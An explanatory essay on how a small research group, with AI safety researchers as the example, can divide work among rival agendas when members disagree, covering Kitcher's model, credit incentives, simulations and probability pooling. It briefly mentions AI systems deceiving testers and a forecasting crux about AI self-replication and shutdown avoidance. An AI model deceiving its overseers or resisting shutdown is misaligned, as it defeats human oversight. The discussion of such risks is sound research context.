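# How a Research Group Should Divide Its Work When Members Disagree About Which Agendas Can Succeed

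## What does a divided research group have to decide?

The division of research labour is how a group of researchers spreads its people and money over different lines of work. Philosophers of science have studied it for whole fields, and economists and decision theorists have studied related problems, such as how to spread investments and how people with different beliefs can choose together. Dividing the work gets harder when a group is small and its members disagree strongly about which lines of work can succeed at all. AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, is a current example because skilled researchers are scarce and disagree about which work deserves their time.

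A research group can let each member work on whatever looks most promising to them, or it can set a portfolio and assign people to it. A portfolio is a division of the group's people and money among agendas, which the members judge as a whole. Individual choice requires no agreement and puts people on work they believe in, but sensible individual choices can still add up to a bad allocation. A portfolio might fix that, although the people who would set it are the ones who disagree. A group can also mix the two, for instance by reserving a few posts for neglected work and leaving the rest to choice.

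### The basic terms

A research agenda is a line of research with its own methods and assumptions, which people pursue over years towards a stated goal. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. They assume that the networks contain structure a human can understand.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. Someone who thinks an agenda has an even chance of reaching its goal has a credence of 0.5 that it will. That chance presumably depends on how many people work on the agenda. An agenda's return function gives its probability of success for each number of workers. The ceiling is the highest probability of success the agenda could reach with unlimited workers. It is usually below 1, because an agenda's assumptions may be false, and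 extra workers cannot make them true.

An agenda's tractability is how much additional work on it raises the chance of reaching the goal. This is the slope of the return function at the agenda's current size. An agenda can have a high ceiling but low tractability, either because progress is slow no matter who works on it or because enough people are already working on it.

### Four things to disagree about

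Two members who disagree about whether to back an agenda may differ over its ceiling, meaning whether it can work at all. They may agree on the ceiling but differ over how quickly the agenda's prospects improve as people are added. They may also differ over how much success would be worth, or they may value different things.

Whether an agenda can work and how fast it responds are factual questions, with right answers even if nobody will learn them for a decade. What the members value is not a factual question in this sense. The worth of success depends partly on the fact of how much harm a solved problem would prevent, and partly on how much weight the members give one sort of harm against another.

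Sorting a real dispute into these categories takes some care. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed the researcher Nora Belrose, who put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of a disastrous, permanent concentration of wealth and power at around 5%. Belrose would probably rank agendas differently from a colleague who fears takeover most. Much of that difference is about probabilities, though it could look like a clash of values. People may also disagree because they define terms differently. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The definitional ones are worth checking early in a research group, because two people can give very different odds that interpretability will "work" when one means a full account of a network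 and the other means a tool that gives useful warnings.

Deep disagreement is disagreement that remains after the parties have shared their evidence and arguments. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives a theoretical reason to find it surprising. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who update their credences by the rules of probability must end up with identical credences if they started with the same ones (their "priors") and if their current credences and their rationality are common knowledge among them. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

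The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the theorem applies in practice. People may well start from different priors, and whatever stops them from sharing their data can also stop them from making their honest estimates common knowledge. So members of a research group can disagree deeply without anyone being stupid or stubborn.

### A running example

Twelve researchers must choose between agenda A and agenda B. They fall into two camps, and the members of each camp share roughly the same estimates of the agendas. Each camp has six members unless stated otherwise.

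| | Ceiling of agenda A | Ceiling of agenda B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camp 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Camp 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With n people on it, an agenda succeeds with probability

ceiling × (1 − e^(−0.3n)).

With nobody working on an agenda, the bracket is zero, and so is the chance of success. Each person who joins closes about 26% of the remaining gap between that chance and its ceiling. One researcher brings it to 26% of the ceiling, two to 45%, and three to 59%. Each newcomer adds less than the one before, and the chance never quite reaches the ceiling. A lone researcher on A has about a 13% chance of success by camp 1's estimate and less than 3% by camp 2's.

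At most one of the agendas can succeed. For example, A and B might rest on incompatible assumptions about the problem, so that if A's are right, B must fail. The group's total chance of success is therefore A's chance plus B's. Nobody in the group is very optimistic, because in each camp's view the two ceilings add up to 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance that neither agenda would work with any number of people.

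The example is simpler than most real disagreements. The camps share their values, value success on either agenda equally, and agree about how fast both agendas respond to added people, so they disagree only about the two ceilings, which is a factual question. The formula also leaves out critical mass, the number of workers below which an agenda returns very little. It assumes that the first person to join adds the most, but some real agendas may need a team before they produce anything.

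### How AI safety researchers disagree

AI safety experts agree closely on some lines of work and disagree widely on others. The best numbers come from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, marking from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

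In the terms above, the importance rating is close to the worth of success, and the tractability rating is close to the steepness of the return function, except that it concerns added money rather than added people. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask about ceilings. They published the variance of the ratings for the areas where experts agreed most and least, and a selection of these variances shows how widely they range.

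| Area | Importance: mean (variance) | Tractability: mean (variance) | Raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (2.63) | 3.33 (2.97) | 12 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (2.95) | 3.17 (2.17) | 6–7 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (2.55) | 3.43 (1.29) | 7–8 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (0.55) | 4.00 (0.33) | 7–8 |
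| Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models | 4.67 (0.50) | 4.22 (0.44) | 9 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 (0.38) | 4.25 (0.20) | 16 |

Feature and circuit analysis is the part of mechanistic interpretability that studies what pieces of a network represent and how they combine. Experts disagreed sharply about its importance. The average rating was 3.43, but with seven raters and a variance of 2.95, at least one must have given a 5 and at least one a 1. Yet nearly all the experts who rated the validation and application of interpretability methods thought well of that work. The disagreement seems to be more about particular agendas within interpretability than about the whole subject.

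These samples are tiny, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional only. Still, 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or more for both importance and tractability. Nearly everyone thought something was worth funding, so the spread in ratings comes from disagreement about which areas, not from general optimism or pessimism about research.

O'Brien and colleagues identify eight areas as highly important but not tractable at the $10 million scale, including work on how language models reason internally. They suggest that these areas need larger programmes over several years, so progress in them seems to require a critical mass of effort.

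McLean's interviews with 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI show the reasons behind such ratings more clearly. They took place between March 2023 and February 2024, when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, so they record the views of that period. When asked what work would reduce existential risk the most, six people named mechanistic interpretability, the most common answer, and two spoke against it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said, "It's hard to imagine succeeding without it, unless we just get lucky." He argued that deception is the main thing to test for, and that searching for deceptive behaviour from the outside proves little, because nobody knows how changes to the search affect the odds of finding it.

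Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted relatively more effort to go to black-box evaluations, which test a model by its outward behaviour. Cotra thought these could deliver up to 85% of what was needed. She accepted that interpretability might deliver all of it after some breakthroughs, but thought it had no traction so far and probably not enough time. The disagreement was over how much progress interpretability could make before a deadline and how useful an imperfect substitute would be.

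Another interviewee, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, came much closer to making a claim about ceilings when he predicted that current theory-only projects would turn out like past ones, which had not worked well. Hubinger defended the old theoretical work, arguing that there had been no capable models to experiment on at the time, and agreed that the best work had since become empirical. An agenda's tractability can change within a few years, and people may agree on how tractable it is now despite disagreeing about its past.

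McLean chose interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, which will have made the field look more divided than it is. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose views are among the most distinctive in the field, and that will have had the opposite effect. The vote counts are minimums, since not every subject came up in every interview.

In a larger survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 AI experts fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the split is mostly between that field and neighbouring ones, and the survey is weaker evidence about disagreement among safety researchers than its size suggests. The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety concepts. Some of the disagreement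 may be shallow, between people who had never exchanged arguments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, debated in August 2026. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, recorded that they began by taking turns stating beliefs, while the other held a hand high or low to show how much he disagreed. Irving held his hand high when Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than humans, is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions. If Yudkowsky is right, every agenda that such institutions could run can achieve only limited success, including Irving's own work on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems as they become more capable.

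Disputes over strategy are similar. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, complained that AI safety advocates had shifted too far towards winning a global pause in AI development and were neglecting preparations for a world without one. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, listed where her impressions differed from those of people around her, such as on whether involving the public is dangerous.

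### Does discussion help?

The best-documented attempt to close such a gap through argument concerned the size of the danger from AI, not research agendas. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes it. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly study the question that divides them. In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records at prediction. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued, online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

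The worried participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the new attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

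Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it either. The participants searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change both sides' views. The best one they found was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as replicating themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

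The remaining disagreements were harder to argue about. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the worried group gave more weight. A research group made up of theorists and experimenters could easily divide the same way. The two sides also tended to care about different evidence. The worried group's top cruxes concerned alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. If research camps are like this, an experiment that would settle the matter for one camp may not change the other's mind.

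An earlier and longer exercise ended the same way. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. However, the tournament set specialists against generalists, and the Institute chose people for the later project because they disagreed strongly. Colleagues in one laboratory start with more similar views and may find it easier to persuade each other.

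*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 study of scientists who had tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields, gives a milder picture. About 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that beliefs had not shifted, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds, which might be more useful to a research group than one side changing its mind. These results rely on participants' own accounts of their open-mindedness.

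Discussion can bring people who disagree to agreement, or close to it. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged private statements on that question and revised them in response to each other until both were content to publish. They report that they convinced each other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot". But this was only one pair, they recorded no credences before and after, and they had used the same procedure in a previous debate without converging, so the exchange is very little evidence of how often discussion works.

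The exchange between Herd and cousin_it also differed from the forecasting projects because it was about how to split effort, which people can agree on even when their probabilities differ. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics remarked that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Agreement is somewhat harder for the twelve researchers, because the ceilings they dispute directly affect where the next person should go. They may still find a division of labour that both camps can accept before either changes its mind about A or B.

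## Why can sensible individual choices add up to a bad allocation?

Suppose first that all twelve researchers accept camp 1's estimates, a ceiling of 0.5 for agenda A and 0.1 for agenda B, and that each joins the agenda that looks more likely to succeed. All twelve join A. Nobody has misjudged the evidence, but by their own estimates the group would have a better chance of success if three of them worked on B instead.

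### Kitcher's argument

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave this problem its standard form in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which begins with an imaginary moment in the history of chemistry. In the late eighteenth century, the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston was losing ground to Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose that just before noon on 23 April 1787, the phlogiston theory had a probability of 0.51 given the evidence and the new chemistry 0.49, and that an experiment at noon swapped the two numbers. If every chemist works on the theory that the evidence favours, they all change sides at once. Kitcher argues that anyone running chemistry as a whole would prefer some chemists to read the evidence less clearly, so that people kept working on both theories.

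Chemists facing such a close call might suspend judgement and look into both theories, but the same problem arises when the evidence is lopsided. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no available force could move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. This was good for geology, even if the arguments against the theory looked better at the time.

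Kitcher works out the mathematics of choosing between two methods. In his story, many chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out ways the atoms might be bonded, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. Only the models would have worked, so the chemists still haven't found the structure.

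Kitcher calls the chemists' actual choice the individually rational distribution, because each person takes up the method they rate highest. The community optimum is the distribution that gives the group its best chance of reaching the goal. To find it, let n of the N chemists use the first method and the rest use the second. If at most one method can succeed, the chance of success is

p1 × (1 − e^(−kn)) + p2 × (1 − e^(−k(N − n))).

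Here p1 and p2 are the ceilings of the two methods, and k measures how quickly each responds to added people. The running example uses this formula with k = 0.3. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, but only to simplify the algebra, and reports similar conclusions without this assumption.

At the best split, an extra person adds the same amount on either side, since otherwise it would pay to move someone across. Setting the two slopes equal gives p1 × e^(−kn) = p2 × e^(−k(N − n)). Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

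n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k.

Dividing the group is best when this n is smaller than N, which happens when

ln p1 − ln p2 < kN.

The left side grows with the gap between the ceilings, and the right side grows with the number of people and how fast the methods respond. So a large group should split even when one method is clearly better, while a small group working on slow methods should split only if the two are close.

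For the twelve researchers, the left side is 1.61 and the right side is 3.6, so they should split. The formula gives n = 8.7, and the best whole-number split is nine people on A and three on B. That split has a 0.526 chance of success, against 0.486 with everyone on A. The twelfth person on A adds about 0.005 to the group's chance, while the first person on B adds about 0.026. A group of five with the same estimates should keep everyone on A, because kN would be 1.5, which is below 1.61.

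Kitcher also treats the choice between two rival theories, one of which must be true. Putting everyone on the more probable theory brings a large gain, u1, if it is true and an equal loss if it is false. Splitting brings a smaller gain, u2, if work on both theories settles which is right, and nothing if it does not. Let q1 and q2 be the probabilities of the two theories, and let p be the highest chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems. With enough people to give both theories a full trial, splitting is better when

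p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1.

In the phlogiston example, q1 − q2 is only 0.02, so splitting is better unless a decisive result is very unlikely or is worth very little compared with having backed the right theory from the start.

### Believing a theory and working on it

Perhaps the problem disappears once we separate believing a theory is true from pursuing it, which means doing research to apply or extend it. All the chemists could believe the better-supported theory while some pursued the other, and the community cares only about what they pursue.

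Kitcher accepts the distinction but doubts that it removes the problem. Someone who wants to hold true beliefs has a reason to pursue the theory that is probably true, since work on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. Pursuing the less promising theory makes sense only when a person considers what colleagues are doing. Kitcher therefore separates the intention to reach the truth oneself from the intention that the community reach it. A chemist moved mainly by the second intention could accept in advance that someone, possibly them, may have to work on the less promising theory.

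A member of camp 1 can therefore work on B without pretending to believe in it. That person can say that B has at most a 10% chance of succeeding and that the group still needs two or three people on it. But this is a lot to ask of people who may spend years on something they expect to fail. Kitcher calls such scientists altruistically rational and concedes that this is an even more bloodless ideal than those historians of science had already criticised.

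### What disagreement does to the allocation

With the disagreement restored, six people think A is much better and six think B is. Each follows their own view, so the group splits six and six without anyone having to be altruistic. The two camps score the possible splits as follows.

| People on A | People on B | Chance of success by camp 1's estimates | Chance of success by camp 2's estimates |
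| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0 | 0.486 | 0.097 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.226 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.526 | 0.390 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.390 | 0.526 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.097 | 0.486 |

Camp 1 thinks half the group is wrong about which agenda is better, yet it scores the even split above having everyone on A. By dividing the group between the agendas, disagreement has partly done what a planner would do. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, suggested something like this in 1977. A field can test a new theory only if some people take it up before the rest are convinced, so its standards must let reasonable people disagree. Kitcher credits Kuhn with posing the problem.

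Disagreement spreads people across the agendas, but nothing ensures that the right number choose each one, so how much it helps depends on how many people happen to be in each camp. Camp 1 prefers the result to an all-A group only if at least six people choose A. With three on A and nine on B, its estimate drops to 0.390.

The simplified version of the problem assumes that everyone shares the same estimates, but Kitcher's general definition also covers people who disagree. Under this definition, individual choice goes wrong when another distribution would give a better chance of success by everyone's estimates. The even split does not go wrong in this sense, because any move towards A looks worse to camp 2 and any move towards B looks worse to camp 1. A planner who wanted to improve on it would have to take a side. If the camps had eleven members and one, individual choice would go wrong,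 since both camps would prefer a split of nine and three. The case for overriding individual choice is therefore clearest when one camp has a large majority.

### Competing for credit

A community that agrees about the evidence can also split between methods if its members want something besides the truth. Kitcher imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize for finding a molecule's structure. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has the same chance of getting the prize. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more chemists choose the better method, each person's share shrinks, until someone would have a better chance of winning by switching to the method with fewer rivals.

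When both methods' chances of success rise quickly as people join, prize seekers divide roughly in proportion to the methods' ceilings, with about p1N/(p1 + p2) people on the first method. For the twelve researchers, that would be ten on A and two on B, a good split. But the chances for agendas A and B rise too slowly to produce it. With everyone on A, each person has about a 0.041 chance of the prize, and the first to move to B would have about 0.026, so nobody moves. The group would need about twenty members before anyone moved to B. If each newcomer closed three-quarters of the remaining gap to the ceiling instead of 26%, the twelve would settle at ten and two, with a total chance of 0.594 against a best possible 0.600.

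Ambition can therefore correct the allocation, but it may not help a small group working on slow agendas. The correction is also weak where an agenda needs a critical mass, because one person switching to it alone cannot make it worthwhile. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory head could help there by moving several people together. People also do not switch as freely as the model assumes. *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* argues that because a scientist always loses something by changing methods, how scientists are trained and recruited strongly affects how a community divides its work.

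Science already has a prize of roughly this kind. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and others who were close get little or none. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule makes sense as a way of allocating researchers. Once somebody has made a discovery, a second success adds little for society, so a prize for second place would reward work of little use.

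*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes how Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme called Marge, which pays each scientist for how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In the running example, Marge would produce the best split, nine and three, because A and B cannot both succeed. If they could, some of the work on B would be wasted whenever A succeeded too, and Marge would still pay for that work. The priority rule draws more people than Marge does to the project with the higher ceiling, which Strevens argued is closer to the best allocation when both projects can succeed.

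A funder or group leader could also change the prizes. Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (2022), proved that giving credit out of proportion to a project's importance can lead people who want only credit to the best allocation for society. In the example of the twelve researchers, if success on B earned about 2.7 times as much credit as success on A, prize seekers who all shared camp 1's estimates would settle at nine and three. But somebody has to set that ratio, and the right ratio depends on the ceilings. Camp 2 would want the bonus to go to A.

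In practice, scientific credit is less lopsided than the priority rule implies. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied more than 1,600 races from 1999 to 2017 in which teams tried to be first to work out a protein's structure. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published. If coming second reduces credit this little, a crowded agenda is more attractive than in Kitcher's model, and fewer people will leave it for a neglected one.

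Competition for credit has other drawbacks that these models leave out. Stein (2021) found that protein structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and that researchers finished them faster but did lower-quality work. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Romero (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, since confirming someone else's result earns no credit for being first. A group that relied on competition to spread its members across agendas might get the spread it wanted but less reliable findings.

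### Who joins the race for a big problem

Kitcher's chemists have already decided to work on the molecule. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models the earlier choice of whether to leave ordinary research for a famous open problem. Scientists in the model differ in "scientific capital", which covers ability, money, staff and contacts. A scientist with twice as much capital is twice as likely to solve the problem in any short period.

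Let V be the reward for solving the problem first, d its difficulty, and x the value of the ordinary work that a scientist gives up, per unit of capital and time. Joining also has a fixed cost F, such as the time needed to learn a technique. If a scientist has capital h and all the participants together have H, the scientist's expected gain from joining is

(V − xd) × h/H − F.

The fraction h/H is the scientist's chance of finishing first. Bergstrom and colleagues give an example with V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4. Alice has capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. If Alice and Bob join, Alice expects to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. Alice and Carol could also form a stable pair, with Bob outside, but that outcome is less plausible because Bob has more to gain than Carol from joining and less to lose if they both join. In general, the model predicts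 that the scientists with the most capital enter the race and everyone else stays out.

Too many people may join, because a newcomer's chance of winning comes partly at the expense of the others' chances, which benefits the newcomer but not society. But too few may join if a solution is worth far more to society than the prestige it brings. The model does not show which error is more common, because that depends on the rewards and costs in each case.

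Bergstrom and colleagues also found that sharing partial results can slow a problem's solution. In another of their examples, two biologists, Daniela and Elton, face a problem with two stages. If they publish the first stage as soon as either solves it, Elton, the weaker competitor, drops out because the second stage alone is not worth the fixed cost. If only a complete solution earns credit, both stay to the end. The expected time to a full solution is about 2.4 units with sharing and 2.3 without. The difference is small, and they built the example to show that sharing can hurt, so it gives a research group little reason to keep secrets. It is more useful as a warning that people who are free to choose may leave a problem once the easy and rewarding part is over.

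### When people see different things

The credit models assume that everyone knows how many others are working on each project and what the true return functions are. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted both assumptions and tested them by simulation.

They placed 500 simulated scientists at random points in a space where distance stands for how hard it is to communicate. Each scientist could see only what others within a certain radius were doing. The scientists started on random projects, then took turns choosing again over ten rounds under the Marge scheme. The two projects had the same ceiling and the same reward, but one needed more people to reach its ceiling. With full information, the scientists behaved as Strevens's model predicts, and most worked on the project that needed more people.

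Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced the radius from about 24 units, at which each scientist could see everyone. At 12 units or fewer, most scientists worked on the easier project, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few of the people on the easier project overestimates how much help it needs and joins it.

In a second set of runs, every scientist could see all the others, but they held different beliefs about how easy each project was. These beliefs varied at random around the true value, so the scientists were right on average. The table gives the share of scientists who ended up on the wrong project. All of these errors left too many scientists on the easier project.

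| Standard deviation of beliefs | True easiness 0.02 and 0.03 | True easiness 0.02 and 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 1% | more than 2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | more than 4% |
| 0.02 | 7% | nearly 12% |

With only 50 scientists, the direction reversed. Even with the smallest spread of beliefs, about 17% moved from the easier project to the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg do not explain the reversal, but another of their results suggests a reason. When few scientists are available, all of them should work on the easier project, so mistakes can only move people away from it. A group of twelve should therefore not assume that its errors will move people toward the easier project.

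When both problems were present, scientists with moderately restricted vision did worse than with either problem alone. With vision radii between 9 and 5 they did better again, because some overrated the harder project, which partly cancelled the rush to the easier one. In practice, a group can't rely on errors to cancel like this.

A small research group can avoid the first problem, not knowing what others are working on, more easily than a whole field can, since twelve people can tell each other. The second problem, disagreement about which projects will succeed, is harder to avoid. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that a project's chance of success can only be a subjective bet, because its assumptions are either sound or not. Phlogiston chemistry, for example, never had an intermediate chance of explaining chemical reactions. They see nothing that would make everyone's bets agree before the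 work is done. Bets clearly differ in AI safety, where the experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues disagreed widely about how tractable some areas are.

Disagreement can hurt a group whose members already coordinate well, although it helps one whose members ignore what the others are doing. This is why these simulations seem to contradict the earlier result that disagreement helps. If all twelve researchers shared camp 1's view and simply chose the better agenda, they would all go to A and have a 0.486 chance of success. Disagreement raises that to 0.501. If they shared camp 1's view but also took account of each other's choices, they would split nine and three and have a 0.526 chance, which disagreement would lower.

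Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that Strevens did not show that the priority rule is valuable for real science. They expect the rule to make the misallocation worse, because it pushes still more people towards the project with the better odds. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later examined how the rule might fail, but still held that it can produce close to the best distribution of scientists.

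### The Independence Thesis

The models so far describe how researchers divide themselves among agendas at a single point in time. But researchers also learn from results and change direction, and a way of learning that works well for one person may work badly for a group. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks study the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. If both claims are true, good advice for a single scientist is not necessarily good advice for a community, or vice versa.

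They use a bandit model, named after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and has to learn which is best while playing. In the scientific version, each researcher repeatedly chooses an action, such as running an experiment based on one theory. Each action can produce results of different value, with probabilities that depend on what the world is like. Researchers see their own results and those of their neighbours in a fixed network. A method is a rule that turns this history into probabilities for the next action.

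A method succeeds if the chance of choosing a best action approaches 1 as research goes on. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues compare the success of a method for someone working alone with the success of a set of methods for a group whose members use only those methods. They prove that neither implies the other.

Suppose a researcher usually repeats whatever has worked best so far but occasionally tries an option at random. Working alone, the researcher experiments with probability 1/n in round n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the researcher never stops trying every option and eventually finds the best one. Now suppose that researchers experiment less when they also see their colleagues' results. In a group of three who share all their results, the probability might fall to 1/n³. Those probabilities add up to only about 1.2 over all rounds, so each researcher soon stops exploring,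 and the group can stay with an inferior option for good. The group explores too little because all its members make the same seemingly reasonable choice to experiment less when they have more evidence.

The second half depends on researchers who each have a favourite option. Each tries that option with probability 1/n and otherwise does whatever has worked best so far. A researcher like this can easily get stuck when working alone, because a lucky first success with a poor option may keep them from ever trying a better one. But if every option is somebody's favourite, someone always keeps testing the best one. Their neighbours see the results and gradually adopt it, and the knowledge spreads through the network. The group therefore succeeds even though no member would be sure to succeed alone.

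Half of the thesis fails under a stricter standard. A method is universally convergent if it finds a best action in any network, even when the researcher's colleagues keep choosing badly forever. Some methods that work for a researcher alone do not meet this standard, such as reinforcement learning, in which a researcher chooses each option in proportion to the rewards seen from it so far. But if every member's method meets the standard, the group must succeed too, so individuals who are rational in this strong sense cannot form an irrational group. The other half of the thesis still holds, because a group of people with favourites can succeed in any surrounding network even though none of its members has a universally convergent method.

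These theorems concern the infinite long run and don't show how fast a group learns, which is a serious limit for a group that expects to have only a few years. In the model, people can also repeat an action indefinitely with the same chances of reward, though a real discovery can happen only once. The researchers with favourites return to their preferred option less and less often and follow the evidence the rest of the time, so they are not dogmatists. A member of camp 2 who keeps testing B fits the proof only if they also watch the results from A.

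The proof also requires every option to have a supporter. Agendas A and B have six each, but if neither camp liked a promising agenda C, the group might never give it a fair trial, however well the members learned from each other.

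## Should the group average its members' estimates?

Suppose camp 1 has nine members and camp 2 has three. If they all follow their own views, nine people work on agenda A and three on agenda B. To plan a portfolio instead, the group needs a single estimate for each agenda, and the obvious way to get one is to average the members' estimates. This is a form of pooling, which means using a formula to combine several people's probabilities into one.

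### Linear and geometric pooling

Linear pooling is a weighted average. If the members give a claim probabilities p1, p2 and so on, and have weights w1, w2 and so on that add up to 1, the pooled probability is

w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + … + wn × pn.

If all twelve researchers count equally, camp 1 has three-quarters of the weight. The pooled ceiling is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4 for A, and 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2 for B. Kitcher's formula then gives n = 7.2, so the best split is seven people on A and five on B.

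| People on A | People on B | Chance by camp 1's estimates | Chance by camp 2's estimates | Chance by pooled estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0 | 0.486 | 0.097 | 0.389 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.526 | 0.390 | 0.492 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.506 |

Camp 2's agenda, B, gets more people than camp 2 has members, because the last few people on A add little even by camp 1's estimates. Moving two of them to B lowers camp 1's estimate by about 0.01 and raises camp 2's by about 0.09.

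The group has to assign people as well as average their estimates, though. If the members adopted the pooled estimates and each joined the more promising agenda, all twelve would join A. By the pooled estimates, that is much worse than if they had never averaged, because their disagreement would have kept three people on B.

Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The group lists possibilities that exclude each other, in this case that A can work, that B can work, and that neither can. For each possibility x it calculates

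p1(x)^w1 × p2(x)^w2 × … × pn(x)^wn,

then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1. The twelve researchers get 0.38 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.45 for neither. The best split is again seven and five.

The formulas differ more when somebody is very sure. If eleven members gave an agenda a 0.5 chance of working and the twelfth gave it no chance, linear pooling would put it at 0.46 and geometric pooling would put it at zero, so under geometric pooling a single member could veto any agenda by calling it impossible. Geometric pooling also depends on how the group lists the possibilities. If the group combines the last two as "A cannot work", A's pooled ceiling falls from 0.378 to 0.366, although nobody has changed their mind.

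The main advantage of geometric pooling is that the group gets the same estimate whether it pools before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a pilot experiment on A goes well, and everyone agrees that this result was four times as likely if A can work as if it can't. Camp 1 moves from 0.5 to 0.8 and camp 2 from 0.1 to 0.31, and the weighted average of their new estimates is 0.68. If the group had averaged first and then updated its pooled 0.4, it would be at 0.73. Geometric pooling gives 0.70 in either order.

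### Whose estimates should count for more?

Linear pooling also gives the same answer in either order if the weights change with the evidence. After the pilot, the group multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had assigned to a good result, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. Camp 1 had thought a good result about twice as likely as camp 2 did, so its share of the weight rises from 0.75 to 0.85, and the average becomes 0.73.

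This amounts to weighting people by their track record. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studied expert judgement, developed a practical version. Experts answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows. They get more weight if their stated probabilities match how often they are right and if their answers are precise.

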